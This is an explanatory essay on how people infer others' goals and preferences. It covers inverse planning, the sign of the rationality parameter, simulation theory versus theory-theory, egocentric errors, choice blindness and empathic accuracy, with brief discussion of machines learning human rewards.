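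Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three alternatives. In one, the student always knows which trucks have come, so he could never walk towards a truck that isn't there. In another, walking takes no effort, so passing the Korean truck reveals much less about his tastes. The third has no planner and converts the direction of movement straight into ratings, using ten adjustable weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second, where participants had to work out from somebody's movements which food was where. They report that the full model closely matched people's judgements in both experiments, and conclude from the comparisons that each of its components contributed.

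They chose the value of β that best matched what the participants said, so β measures people's expectations of how reliable a hungry student is, not how reliable hungry students actually are.

### The sign of beta

Nobody in these experiments had a reason to consider a negative β. The instructions for the first maze task said that each alien was moving towards a goal, which would have made no sense if the alien avoided what it wanted. The experiments show how people reason once they have assumed that an agent is competent, but they can't show what justifies that assumption. A small calculation shows how much depends on it.

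Take the woman who is standing between a coffee stall and a tea stall. If she wants coffee, a step towards the coffee is worth one unit more to her than a step towards the tea. If she wants tea, it is worth one unit less. With β = 2, the probability that she steps towards the coffee is

e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88 if she wants coffee, and 1 / (e² + 1) = 0.12 if she wants tea.

Each step she takes towards the coffee multiplies the odds that she wants it by about 7.4, so an observer who starts with even odds is 88% sure after one step, 98% after two and 99.8% after three.

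Now suppose the observer allows a probability q that the woman is anti-rational. If she is, her β is −2, so she favours the worse option as strongly as a normal walker favours the better one. This makes four possibilities.

| | Probability beforehand | Probability of a step towards the coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Wants coffee, β = 2 | (1 − q)/2 | 0.88 |
| Wants tea, β = 2 | (1 − q)/2 | 0.12 |
| Wants coffee, β = −2 | q/2 | 0.12 |
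| Wants tea, β = −2 | q/2 | 0.88 |

The first and last rows predict the same steps with the same probabilities. As she keeps walking towards the coffee, the probabilities of the two middle rows soon become negligible, but the ratio between the first and last stays the same. The next table gives the observer's probability that she wants coffee.

| Steps towards the coffee | q = 0 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 |
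|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.873 | 0.805 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.886 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.898 | 0.5 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

At q = 0.5, the observer learns nothing about what she wants to drink, however long they watch her. At q = 0.01, the observer learns almost as quickly as somebody who never considered that she might be anti-rational, but their confidence approaches a limit of 99%. In every column, the probability that she is anti-rational stays at q at every step.

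So a person who infers goals easily must start with a q that is zero or very small. A one per cent doubt would rarely change what anyone does about a stranger's coffee, which may be why people don't notice the assumption.

The observer can learn something about the size of β by watching. If about 88 of the woman's next 100 steps go the same way, its size is about 2, assuming the value difference is one unit. (A difference of two units with a β of 1 would produce the same steps, so the strength of her wish and the steadiness of her planning are also hard to separate.) But the observer can't tell from the steps whether β is positive or negative. Skalse and Abate's result, that an observer can misjudge how noisy an agent is and still rank its options correctly, concerns mistakes about the size of β, whereas a mistake about its sign reverses the whole ranking.

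The observer can learn the sign of β from the woman's walk, but only if the observer already thinks one goal is more likely than the other. The table gave coffee and tea even odds. Suppose instead that the observer starts out 90% sure that she wants coffee, perhaps because nearly everybody in town does, and has no idea whether she is competent, so q = 0.5. She walks to the coffee stall. After enough steps, the observer is 90% sure that her β is positive, and still exactly 90% sure that she wants coffee.

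People have strong opinions of this sort. When a man runs out of a burning building, observers can assume that he wants to live and conclude that he is competent, without having to assume his competence first. An observer could collect many such cases and generalise from them to strangers choosing drinks. I think this is the most plausible way for learning to contribute to the sign of β, but the opinion about burning buildings is itself a normative assumption, which observers could not have learned from behaviour alone, however many people they watched.

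### The mistakes people expect

This account doesn't require people to be rational. Baker says only that people tacitly expect others to behave more or less rationally in particular situations, and then attribute to them whatever beliefs and desires make their behaviour look most sensible. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) say that their proposal doesn't require rationality either. They propose that people, from early childhood, understand others as choosing whatever brings the most reward for the least cost. This describes what people *think* other people do. Economists once hoped that a theory of this kind would predict what people actually do, but in many settings it fails. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that everyday ideas about physics are also wrong, but still good enough for getting around.

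Their experiments show that children do more than count choices. Five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were nearer. The puppet had chosen each snack once, but the children said that it preferred crackers. Suppose the puppet values crackers at 5 and cookies at 4, and the effort of walking subtracts 1 for a short trip and 3 for a long one. At equal distances, crackers come out 1 ahead. When the cookies are nearer, they come to 4 − 1 = 3 and the crackers to only 5 − 3 = 2.

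Children can also reason in the other direction, from what someone wants to what they find difficult. In another experiment, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and a second liked both equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took the cookies. Asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers, though neither had tried. As with the man and the burning building, knowing what the puppet wants makes its behaviour evidence about its abilities.

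The theory also allows for mistakes, but only of certain kinds. Agents act on the rewards and costs they expect, which may not be the ones they get. In one experiment, four-year-olds saw two puppets reach for a rambutan (a hairy tropical fruit) instead of an African cucumber, after which one puppet said "yuck". The children judged that this puppet had never seen the fruits before. They explained its bad choice by ignorance, and kept the assumption that agents choose what they expect to like, rather than concluding that it had deliberately chosen something it hated. Agents may also hesitate when two options are worth nearly the same to them, so an observer can treat hesitation as a sign that someone has no strong preference.

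Jara-Ettinger and colleagues recognise that the same behaviour can often be divided into costs and rewards in several ways. A man who walks to a distant café may be putting up with the walk to get coffee, or he may want the walk and merely tolerate the coffee. They suggest that people assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, and turn to other readings when that assumption fails. This default works as a prior about goals.

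We can learn little from the default about how much irrationality, in numerical terms, people allow for. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, come closer to a numerical estimate. They used choices that didn't involve walking, such as a person choosing between bags of sweets, and assumed that a bag's value is the sum of the values of its contents. Their formula for the choice is the one given above with β set to 1.

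In their first experiment, people ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for one sweet, X. Two of these choices illustrate the logic. In one, somebody takes a single X and turns down four single sweets of other kinds. In the other, somebody takes a bag holding X and three other sweets and turns down a single sweet. Suppose an ordinary sweet is worth 1, and X is worth 3 to people who especially like it and 1 to everybody else.

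| Choice | Probability for an enthusiast | Probability for anyone else | Chance of an enthusiast, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over four other single sweets | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| X and three others over one sweet | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.51 |

Nearly everybody would take four sweets over one, so the second choice reveals almost nothing. Participants agreed, placing the first choice at the strong end of their ranking and the second much lower. Social psychologists had earlier reached some of the same conclusions through rules of thumb, such as that a choice is informative when the chosen option has something the others lack. Jern and colleagues object that nobody has a complete list of such rules, or a way to decide between them when they conflict. Their model needs only an assumption about how people choose. In their second experiment, which repeated and extended Newtson's 1974 study,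 the model also predicted a result that the earlier accounts could not explain.

The third experiment used eight choices and found that participants did not expect the people they were judging to maximise utility perfectly. Someone who did expect this would take a single choice of coffee over tea as proof that the chooser preferred coffee, whereas the participants kept some doubt.

Jern and colleagues added randomness to their model to account for hidden factors in a choice, and an observer can consider such factors without thinking anyone has made a mistake. For example, the woman may buy tea today because her friend works at the tea stall. A finite β can therefore reflect either the chooser's lapses or the observer's ignorance of her reasons, and it is positive in both cases.

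Random lapses are also the mildest kind of irrationality. People make systematic errors too, such as giving in to whatever is close at hand. In 2016, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman investigated how adults allow for departures from optimal choice when they reason about other people's decisions. An observer who knows what form a bias takes can sometimes detect it. Shah's smoker might take a longer way home to avoid passing the tobacconist, yet buy a packet whenever he does pass. A weakness that he knows about explains both habits, whereas a settled love of cigarettes or random lapses would not explain the detour very well. But the observer can infer this weakness only by assuming that the rest of his planning is sound, and so that he chose the long way home for a good reason.

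### Whether the brain does the sum

A good match between a model and people's ratings doesn't show that people carry out the model's calculation. In the first maze task, the simple rule and the full model work quite differently, yet they gave almost the same answers to most of the questions, and it took a few carefully designed animations to separate them. Some third procedure might match the full model on all 99 questions.

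Working back from actions to goals is also much harder than planning, Baker notes, because the observer may have to search a very large space of possible goals and plan for each one. This is manageable in a grid with three letters. When the agent may have false beliefs, exact planning quickly becomes too long for any computer to carry out, yet people watching the student and the food trucks seem to manage. They must be using shortcuts, so inverse planning is better understood as an account of the answers people reach, and the assumptions that would justify them, than of the steps they take.

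Baker averaged the ratings across participants before comparing them with his models, which also hides individual judgements. If A is rated twice as likely as B on average, each person may hold that graded opinion, or two-thirds of the group may feel fairly sure of A and the other third fairly sure of B. The rating scale let people express doubt, so the second possibility is probably not the full explanation, but a correlation with the average can't rule it out. The groups were also small, and all three came from MIT's pool of volunteers, who may be unusually ready to treat an alien's movements as a shortest-route problem.

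We also can't tell from the fit which of the proposed explanations of where the assumption comes from is right. The same formula would describe an observer who expects all agents to take efficient routes and one who asks herself which way she would go to reach B. An experimenter could tell these apart by first measuring how each person finds a way through the mazes, then checking whether people with odd habits attribute the same habits to the aliens.

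### Leaving the assumption out

A program starts with only the expectations its designers give it, so it can be used to test what happens when nobody supplies an assumption about how people plan. Engineers who want a machine to learn people's goals usually build in noisy rationality, with a positive β. Since people have systematic biases, a natural alternative is to let the machine learn how people plan from the data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, a year after Shah wondered in print why people find the problem so easy.

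The researchers simulated agents that moved around small grids with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. A program then had to infer the agents' rewards from their behaviour. It used a neural network instead of a fixed planner, and training adjusted both the network and the rewards until together they reproduced what the agents did. When the program learned both at once with no further assumptions, plans based on the inferred rewards earned almost nothing under the agents' true rewards. This result is expected given the impossibility proof, because nothing in the training favoured the correct pair of planner and rewards.

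Two additions helped. In one, the researchers trained the network to plan almost optimally before letting it adjust to the biased agents. This corresponds to starting the calculation about the coffee drinker with a very small q. In the other, they gave the program the true rewards for some of the grids. It could learn from those how the agents planned and use that to infer the unknown rewards in the other grids, much as an observer who knows what people want in a fire can learn how competent they are.

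The gains were modest. A learned planner could do better than one that assumed the wrong bias, but a neural network only approximates the planning that an exact algorithm does, and this hurt the program more than its flexibility helped. Shah and colleagues concluded that machines would, for the time being, need something between pure learning and building in all the assumptions about human biases. Better networks could reduce the approximation error, but the program would still need a starting point or some known rewards.

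Language models are trained on text full of people explaining one another's actions, and in nearly all of it somebody who walks to a coffee stall wants coffee. A model that learns to continue such text well will learn to give the same explanations, so it can pick up the human assumption without an engineer writing it down. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the text gives the model people's interpretations of behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

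Researchers can show an AI system a film of moving triangles and compare its answers with those of human viewers. This tests whether the system interprets the scene as people do, so a system could pass every test of this kind and still make all the mistakes people make about what others want.

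## Two travellers who miss their flights: using one's own mind as the model

Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a limousine to the airport, where their flights are due to leave at the same time. They hit a traffic jam and arrive half an hour after the scheduled departure. Mr Crane learns that his flight left on time. Mr Tees learns that his left 25 minutes late, only five minutes ago. Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, asked students which man would be more upset, and 96% said Mr Tees.

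It is harder to explain why Mr Tees suffers more, since both men missed their flights, both expected to, and neither could have done anything about the traffic. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that he can more easily imagine having caught his plane. A journey five minutes quicker is easier to picture than one half an hour quicker.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman used this result in an argument about how people understand each other. The students had probably never learned a law about near misses that covers travellers who had already given up hope. Goldman thought it more likely that they imagined themselves in each man's place and noticed how they felt. This is the central idea of *simulation theory*, which says that people use their own minds as models of other minds. Its rival, the *theory-theory*, says that they rely on knowledge about how minds work, most of which they could not state.

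The students might have known a rule of thumb about near misses, so their answer doesn't settle whether they used their own minds as the model. Another Kahneman and Tversky experiment suggests that such rules would have to be surprisingly detailed. Students read about a banker who died when a truck hit his car at a crossing, and completed his family's thought, "If only…". When he had taken an unusual route home, 33 students changed the route and two changed the time he left work. When he had left early and driven his usual way, eight changed the route and 16 changed the time. Nobody wished that he had reached the crossing two or three seconds sooner, although that would have saved him. Few people could have written down these patterns in advance, but anyone who imagines the accident will probably reproduce them.

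Kahneman and Tversky were studying how people imagine events turning out differently, which is not quite the same as imagining another mind. Nobody seems to have checked the students' answer against real travellers. Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, knew of no such test, though they suspected the students were right.

### Making a decision without acting on it

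The example of the woman who sets off for a coffee stall that closed last night shows how a simulation works. An observer who knows that the stall has closed pretends to want coffee and to believe that it is open, then feeds these pretended states into the process that normally makes their own decisions. Because this process is running "off-line", cut off from action, it produces only a pretended decision to walk to the stall, and the observer stays put. The observer then ascribes that decision to the woman and predicts that she will go there.

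The observer doesn't need to know how decisions work to use their own mind as a model. The philosopher Jane Heal compares this to testing a model aircraft in a wind tunnel. An engineer who can't calculate the airflow can still learn how the real aircraft would behave by measuring the model, provided the two are enough alike.

Heal and Robert Gordon both proposed modern versions of the theory in 1986, and Goldman became its best-known defender soon afterwards. They disagree about what simulation involves (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, 1997). In Goldman's version, the observer simulates a state, looks inward to see what kind of state it is, and then judges that the other person has it. The last two steps require the observer to have concepts such as "disappointment".

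Gordon thinks that people usually manage without the last two. In his view, an observer can imagine *being* Mr Tees, not just being in his situation, as an actor becomes a character, so that for the moment "I" refers to Mr Tees. If Mr Tees is terrified of flying, an observer who only imagines being in his situation will imagine frustration, while one who imagines being him may imagine relief.

Goldman treats simulation as a hypothesis in cognitive science, while Heal holds that we can know *a priori*, without experiment, that it plays some role. She thinks that to find out what somebody will conclude from a set of premises, we have to think about the premises ourselves. She limits her claim to cases where one thought makes the next intelligible, and takes no position on which brain mechanisms are involved.

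### From the action back to the goal

So far the observer has started with a goal and predicted an action. To infer a goal, the observer has to work backwards, trying out pretended goals and keeping those that would have led to what the other person did. An observer who sees the woman walk past the tea stall and buy coffee can start by pretending to want tea. That goal would have led to the tea stall, so the observer rejects it and tries pretending to want coffee, which would have led to what she did.

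There are too many possible goals to try them all. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, describes how the surroundings can narrow the search. If somebody looks frightened, we follow her gaze and use our own sense of what is frightening to pick out the cause. If a rival for an award looks elated beside the list of winners, we realise that she has probably seen her own name, because we would be pleased to see ours and we adjust for her being somebody else.

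This procedure gets round the impossibility proof. Let p₀ be the observer's own planner. The observer looks for a reward function R that satisfies

p₀(R) = π,

where π is the policy that the other person follows. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies when the planner can vary too. With the planner fixed at p₀, most reward functions drop out.

The observer uses their own mind as the planner and never considers an anti-rational one. In the calculation about the coffee drinker, this has the same effect as setting q, the probability that she is anti-rational, to exactly zero, though the observer has no opinion about q. That would help to explain why people find goal inference so easy, and why an explanation that reverses both the goal and the planner seems like a trick to them.

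Like the principle of humanity, simulation relies on other people being similar to the observer, not on their being rational. An observer who buys a cake whenever he passes a bakery, and wishes he didn't, can understand why a friend avoids the street with the bakery. Someone who assumes that people are rational would first need to add this weakness to their model of the friend.

"Others plan as I do" is still a normative assumption, but nobody has to learn it or even believe it, because it is built into using one's own mind as the model.

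### Fifty dollars now or a hundred next month

If people use themselves as models for others, they should make *egocentric errors* about people who differ from them. These are mistakes that lean towards the observer's own state, knowledge or preferences.

Suppose a man can have $50 now or $100 next month, and takes the $50. A colleague who is watching wants to know why. Let d be the value today of a dollar that arrives in a month, for someone who will find it just as useful then. Let n be how useful a dollar is to the man today compared with next month, so that n = 1 if his circumstances stay the same. He takes the $50 if

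50 × n > 100 × d, or n > 2d.

His colleague is patient and has a d of 0.98. The man is impatient and has a d of 0.45. (All the figures are invented.)

| Value of d | $100 next month is worth, when n = 1 | To take the $50, n must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, the colleague's | $98 | 1.96 |
| 0.45, the man's own | $45 | 0.90 |

The colleague interprets the choice using her own planner, which would make the same choice only if n were nearly 2. She concludes that he needs the money badly, perhaps because his rent is late. In fact n is 1, and he chose as he did because he doesn't like waiting.

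The error also works in reverse. If the impatient man watches her choose the $100, he will infer that her n is below 0.90, and may suppose that she has a large bill to pay next month. Each mistakes a difference in planning for a difference in circumstances. Skalse and Abate show that a small mistake about discounting can lead an observer to a very wrong reward function, which suggests that such errors can be large.

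More observation can help. If the man takes the $50 every month for a year, his colleague has to assume he had an emergency every month or accept that he is impatient.

An observer with a fixed theory that everybody is patient would misread the man in the same way. But everyone who held that theory would make the same mistake, whereas under simulation the mistake depends on the observer. Researchers can therefore test simulation theory by measuring a trait in observers and checking whether it affects how they judge other people.

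### Why observers agree with each other

Armstrong's explanation of goal inference is close to simulation theory. In *Humans interpreting humans*, he lists statements that almost everyone accepts, such as that someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry with you, or that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. He argues that natural selection tends towards simple solutions, so people evolved the same kind of machinery for judging each other, which he calls an empathy module. They also use it to judge themselves.

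If Ann and Bob both watch Carol, their modules will therefore produce similar accounts of what she wants. Carol also knows what went through her mind, but her own module will usually produce much the same account. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* adds that people's goals, their understanding of their own rationality and their expectations of each other evolved together, which is why the module also predicts behaviour well.

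This explains how observers can agree on a goal without anyone having deduced it from behaviour alone. Armstrong then adopts the normative assumption that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about them. He adds this assumption to the evidence and doesn't claim to have derived it.

If Carol judges herself with the same machinery that Ann and Bob use to judge her, her agreement isn't independent evidence that they have understood her, though people generally treat it as confirmation. Two thermometers from a faulty batch can similarly show the same wrong temperature. Successful predictions don't establish that Ann and Bob have understood Carol either, because the reversed reading of her leads to exactly the same predictions.

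### Explaining a choice one did not make

Experiments on *choice blindness* show that people can sincerely accept a wrong account of their own choices. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but on some trials used a card trick to hand over the other one. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they generally explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected, and some mentioned features that only that face had, such as earrings.

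These participants had made the choice themselves a few seconds earlier, but they seem to have explained it much as a stranger would, by looking at the photograph and finding something to like about it. If a bystander who missed the trick had suggested that a participant liked the earrings, the participant might well have agreed, and both would have been wrong about a choice made in front of them.

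People often have only a weak preference between two unfamiliar faces, which might make them unusually easy to fool. In a later study, Hall, Johansson and colleagues tried the trick on supermarket shoppers who were tasting jam and smelling tea. Shoppers noticed no more than half the swaps, even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. These were still minor choices, and the results don't show that people would miss a change to something as important as their job or spouse.

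The experiments suggest that when Carol and her observers agree on why she bought the coffee, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The experiments cast less doubt on the belief that she wanted coffee. The experimenters had to assume that people first point to the face they like better, since otherwise the participants would have had no true preference to get wrong.

### Sandwich boards and thirsty hikers

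People often expect others to be like themselves. In 1977, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board with a slogan such as "Eat at Joe's". Those who agreed thought 62% of other students would agree too, and those who refused thought 67% would refuse. Psychologists call this the *false consensus effect*, in which people think their own choice is more common than those who chose differently think it is. Each group also drew stronger conclusions about the character of someone who made the opposite choice.

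Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that such estimates can be perfectly sensible. Suppose a student has no idea how many others would wear the board, so that every proportion from none to all seems equally likely. Her own decision is a sample of one. By the usual rule for updating on a sample of this kind, she should now expect the proportion who would decide as she did to be

(1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 0.67.

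Both groups' estimates were close to this figure. In 1994, however, Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement found that people kept projecting their own answers onto others even when they had information about other people's answers. They gave their own answer more weight than somebody else's, though it was no more informative. Part of the effect therefore seems to be a real egocentric error.

A person could make this error without simulating anything. Stich and Nichols imagine that Nichols has to predict who Stich thinks would become president if Bill Clinton died. Even if Nichols uses a theory of how people reason, he needs to know what Stich already believes. The obvious shortcut is to assume that Stich shares his own beliefs that the vice-president takes over and that the vice-president is Al Gore. People could therefore project their own beliefs onto others whether they predict them by simulation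 or by using a theory.

It is harder to explain with the theory-theory why people project their own bodily states onto others. In 2003, Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym about hikers who were lost without food or water. Those who had just exercised were more likely than those about to exercise to say that thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger. Their predictions about the hikers also followed their predictions about how they themselves would feel in the hikers' place. A stored theory about hikers should give the same answer before and after a workout, but if people simulate being the hikers, their own thirst could easily affect the answer.

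Theory-theorists could reply that being thirsty makes people think of whatever they know about thirst, but simulation predicts the result more directly. The result also suggests that observers can't keep pretended states fully apart from real ones. In *Without pretense*, Tooming criticises Goldman on a related point, questioning whether pretend desires can form a separate category from real ones at all.

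### Lottery tickets and mugs

If the observer has a good model, ignorance about psychology should not make their predictions worse. Stich and Nichols look for cases where people have the right model and still make the wrong prediction.

In a 1975 experiment by Ellen Langer, people who had picked their own lottery ticket demanded more to sell it than people who had been given one. Other researchers later showed observers one of two videotapes, which differed only in whether the ticket-holder picked the ticket. Observers who saw the ticket-holder pick it did not predict a higher price than those who saw the other tape. If they had used their own decision-making to predict the price, the effect of picking the ticket should have raised their predictions too, even if they had never heard of it. They would make this mistake if they were using a theory that left the effect out.

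In 1995, George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler had people examine a mug, imagine owning it, and predict the lowest price they would accept for it. Soon afterwards, they were given a mug and asked for more than they had predicted. They were predicting their own behaviour a short time ahead, so the error can't have come from a difference between one person's mind and another's.

Heal replied that simulation covers only thoughts that follow intelligibly from one another, and that owning a mug gives nobody a good reason to value it more. Stich and Nichols object that Mr Tees has no good reason to be more upset than Mr Crane, yet people predict that he will be. They also cite the well-known problem about Linda, a bright former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every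 feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In Stich and Nichols's informal trials, observers were good at predicting this mistake. Stich and Nichols conclude that Heal counts an effect as intelligible whenever people happen to predict it.

That criticism seems fair, but Stich and Nichols suggest a fix. Perhaps some mental processes respond to pretended states and others only to real ones, and researchers have to find out which is which. They admit that this can explain any wrong prediction after the event, and that the theory-theory has the same fault, since its defenders can always say that the observer's theory was incomplete.

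The mug and hiker results may have more in common than this debate suggests. Somebody who doesn't own a mug sets the price too close to what a non-owner would pay, and somebody who is thirsty gives too much weight to thirst. In both cases, the observer's present state distorts the state they imagine. The mug result counts against accurate simulation, but it is roughly what we would expect if people simulate imperfectly.

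### Fast and slow puzzle-solvers

In *No signatures of first-person biases in Theory of Mind judgments about thinking*, Berke, Sterling and colleagues tested for the kind of effect illustrated by the example of the impatient man. They measured a trait in observers and checked whether it affected how the observers judged someone else. They used Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let a red car out.

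The 300 participants watched videos of puzzles that a character called Alex was supposedly solving. After a pause of 12.5 to 52.5 seconds, the words "Got it!" appeared, followed by the solution. Participants judged how much of the pause Alex had spent thinking and how much daydreaming. They then solved six other puzzles while the researchers timed them.

If people use their own speed as a standard, a fast solver should think Alex ought to have finished sooner and must have been daydreaming. All but six of the participants said they had tried to solve Alex's puzzles themselves, but their own speed had no detectable effect on their judgements. The researchers had expected a negative correlation between solving time and judgements of daydreaming if people were projecting their own speed. In the simplest analysis, the correlation was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.16. A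 second analysis, which allowed for the difficulty of the puzzles each person had solved, gave 0.04. A third used each person's speed to predict each of their judgements, and did no better than when the researchers shuffled the speeds between participants.

These results are hard to reconcile with pure projection, at least of thinking speed. A small effect could have gone unnoticed, but not a strong one. The results fit better with simulation followed by a correction. Participants may have tried a puzzle to see how hard it was, then used what they knew about other people to judge how long Alex would need. But they could also have ignored their own attempts and judged the difficulty from the solution, which they saw before answering.

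Berke and colleagues point out that an observer can easily correct for speed by scaling a time up or down. A beginner who doesn't know what strategies experts use has no such simple correction. The patient colleague may be in a similar position if she has never known anyone to give up $50 to save a month.

### Mirror neurons

In the early 1990s, neuroscientists in Parma led by Giacomo Rizzolatti seemed to have found simulation in single brain cells. They were recording from neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, while a macaque picked up objects. Between trials, some of these neurons also fired when the monkey stood still and watched an experimenter grasp things. The researchers named these cells *mirror neurons*. Earlier work had shown that certain neurons in this area respond to grasping with either hand, so many researchers took those neurons to represent an action's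 aim rather than a particular movement.

Others reported similar overlaps in people. In a 2003 brain-scanning study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, foul smells and videos of disgusted faces activated the same area. Goldman and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese had already argued in 1998 that mirror neurons supported simulation theory.

Critics doubt that this mirroring produces understanding. Csibra argued in 2007 that an observer may first work out the goal by other means, and that the motor system then reproduces the action, perhaps to predict what comes next. Gregory Hickok has pointed out that people can understand actions they are unable to perform, and infants attribute goals even to movements no human body could make. Cecilia Heyes has proposed that the cells acquire their mirroring properties through ordinary learning, since a monkey that grasps a nut usually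 sees its own hand doing so.

The findings would explain little about the coffee drinker even if the critics were wrong. A neuron that responds to grasping might help the observer recognise that she is reaching for the cup, but it can't reveal whether she likes what is in it.

### Mixed accounts

Since neither theory fits all the evidence, many philosophers and psychologists now accept a mixture of the two. Stich and Nichols suggest that people might simulate what someone would infer from new information, then use a theory to predict what she will decide. The reverse is equally possible. Stich and Nichols also complain that "simulation" now covers so many processes that asking whether it occurs is useless. For example, someone who adds up a column of figures to find out what total a friend will get is using her own mind as a model, and nobody denies that people do this.

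Applying even a simple rule may require some simulation. If we know that Little Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and he has just found one, we can conclude that he is happy without putting ourselves in his place. But everyone can think of cases where finding a dollar would upset him, and we may recognise them by imagining his situation rather than by consulting a list of exceptions.

How much people rely on a stored theory or on simulation affects what they can correct when they infer goals. A stored theory can include the fact that many people are impatient. A simulation can include it only if the observer's own planner, or its output, is adjusted. The participants who judged Alex seem to have adjusted for speed in this way.

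### Starting from a shared world

Gordon's 2025 restatement of simulation theory makes such corrections central. He borrows the idea of inverse planning from Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum but thinks they made it too complicated. In their account, the observer reasons backwards through a *model* of how people plan. Gordon asks why a brain that already has a planning system would build a model of one when it could run the system itself in reverse. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum acknowledged in 2009 that goal inference might work this way.

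Gordon also argues that the observer starts from facts about the world rather than from anybody's beliefs and desires. If there is a puddle in the path, the observer takes it into account both in making their own plans and in interpreting what everyone else does. We usually say that a woman stepped aside because there was a puddle, rather than because she believed there was one. Gordon calls this *agent-neutral coding*, because the observer uses the same information for themselves and for others until someone's behaviour doesn't fit it. If a man looking at his phone walks straight into the puddle, the observer stops assuming that his plans took account of it and concludes that he hadn't seen it.

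Gordon compares this with video compression, which treats each frame as a copy of the last and stores only the changes. Most of the time, using oneself as the model for another person requires little correction, so the method takes little effort. This would help explain why people infer goals so quickly. He adds that the method should work best in small groups whose members know the same places and value the same things, and less well between distant cultures.

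His main argument is that using one system for both jobs is efficient, but brains don't always use the most efficient method available. As evidence that people do use one system, he cites experiments in which watching someone else's movement interferes with making one's own, especially when the observed movement has a visible goal. This interference suggests that the two tasks share resources, but it doesn't show that the planning system itself works out the goal.

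If Gordon is right, people start by treating everyone as an extension of their own world and adjust only when a prediction fails. The impatient man's colleague should eventually discover his impatience, because he will keep taking the $50 when the colleague expects him to wait. Observers should also discover differences between people whose minds work differently, if they notice the failed predictions and know what to change. They would never discover that the woman who always buys coffee loathes it, because she does exactly what they expect.

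## Autistic and non-autistic adults reading each other: when human minds differ

Simulation theory predicts that people will have trouble reading minds unlike their own. Researchers can test this by asking autistic and non-autistic adults to read members of both groups. But people also misread those who are much like themselves, so it helps to know first how accurately people usually read each other.

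### Stopping the tape

The psychologist William Ickes measures what he calls *empathic accuracy* by filming a conversation between two people. Each person watches the tape alone, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. They then watch the tape again, stopping where the other person did, and guess what that person was thinking or feeling. Raters compare each guess with what the other person wrote. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, a guess earned two points for essentially the same content, one for similar content and none for anything else. A person's score was the percentage of possible points.

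In an interview with Bye (2011), Ickes said that empathic accuracy averages about 20% for strangers and 30% for close friends, with married couples doing about as well as friends or slightly better. He put the baseline at about 5% and the apparent upper limit at about 60%. The men in the couples study averaged 20% for their partners' thoughts, no better than Ickes's strangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy* gives a range of 25–35% and adds that people are poor judges of their own accuracy.

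If a stranger makes ten guesses, each worth up to two points, a score of 20% is four points. The stranger could get that score with two thoughts right and eight wrong, or four roughly right and six wrong.

Ickes's task requires people to infer much more than a goal, so these low scores don't contradict the claim that people infer goals easily. If a woman asks where the coffee machine is, everyone in the room knows what she wants. She may also be wondering what to cook for dinner, which nothing she does will reveal.

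Most of people's accuracy seems to come from listening. Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, describe experiments in which people who only heard a speaker did about as well as people who also saw the video. Those who saw the video but couldn't make out the words did much worse, and even a bare transcript was more useful than video alone. Ickes's scoring also relies on words, since it treats people's own reports as the truth about what they were thinking. The choice-blindness experiments are a reason for some caution about such reports.

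### Five minutes in a partner's shoes

Many people believe that they can understand others better by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, described several tests to 336 people, such as recognising emotions in faces or predicting a partner's taste in films. About 68% expected people to do better if told to adopt the other person's perspective. The researchers then ran 25 experiments and found that these instructions did not consistently improve accuracy and, if anything, slightly reduced it.

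Their last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. It involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with 20 opinion statements. Some predictors could use any strategy they liked. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. The rest first spent five minutes asking their partner about either all 20 statements or half of them.

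| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought they had right | Average error on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.90 | 12.60 | 1.46 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 | 1.71 |
| Asked about the even-numbered half | 7.43 | 14.45 | 1.15 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered half | 6.35 | 13.53 | 1.21 |
| Asked about all of them | 8.60 | 14.80 | 0.88 |

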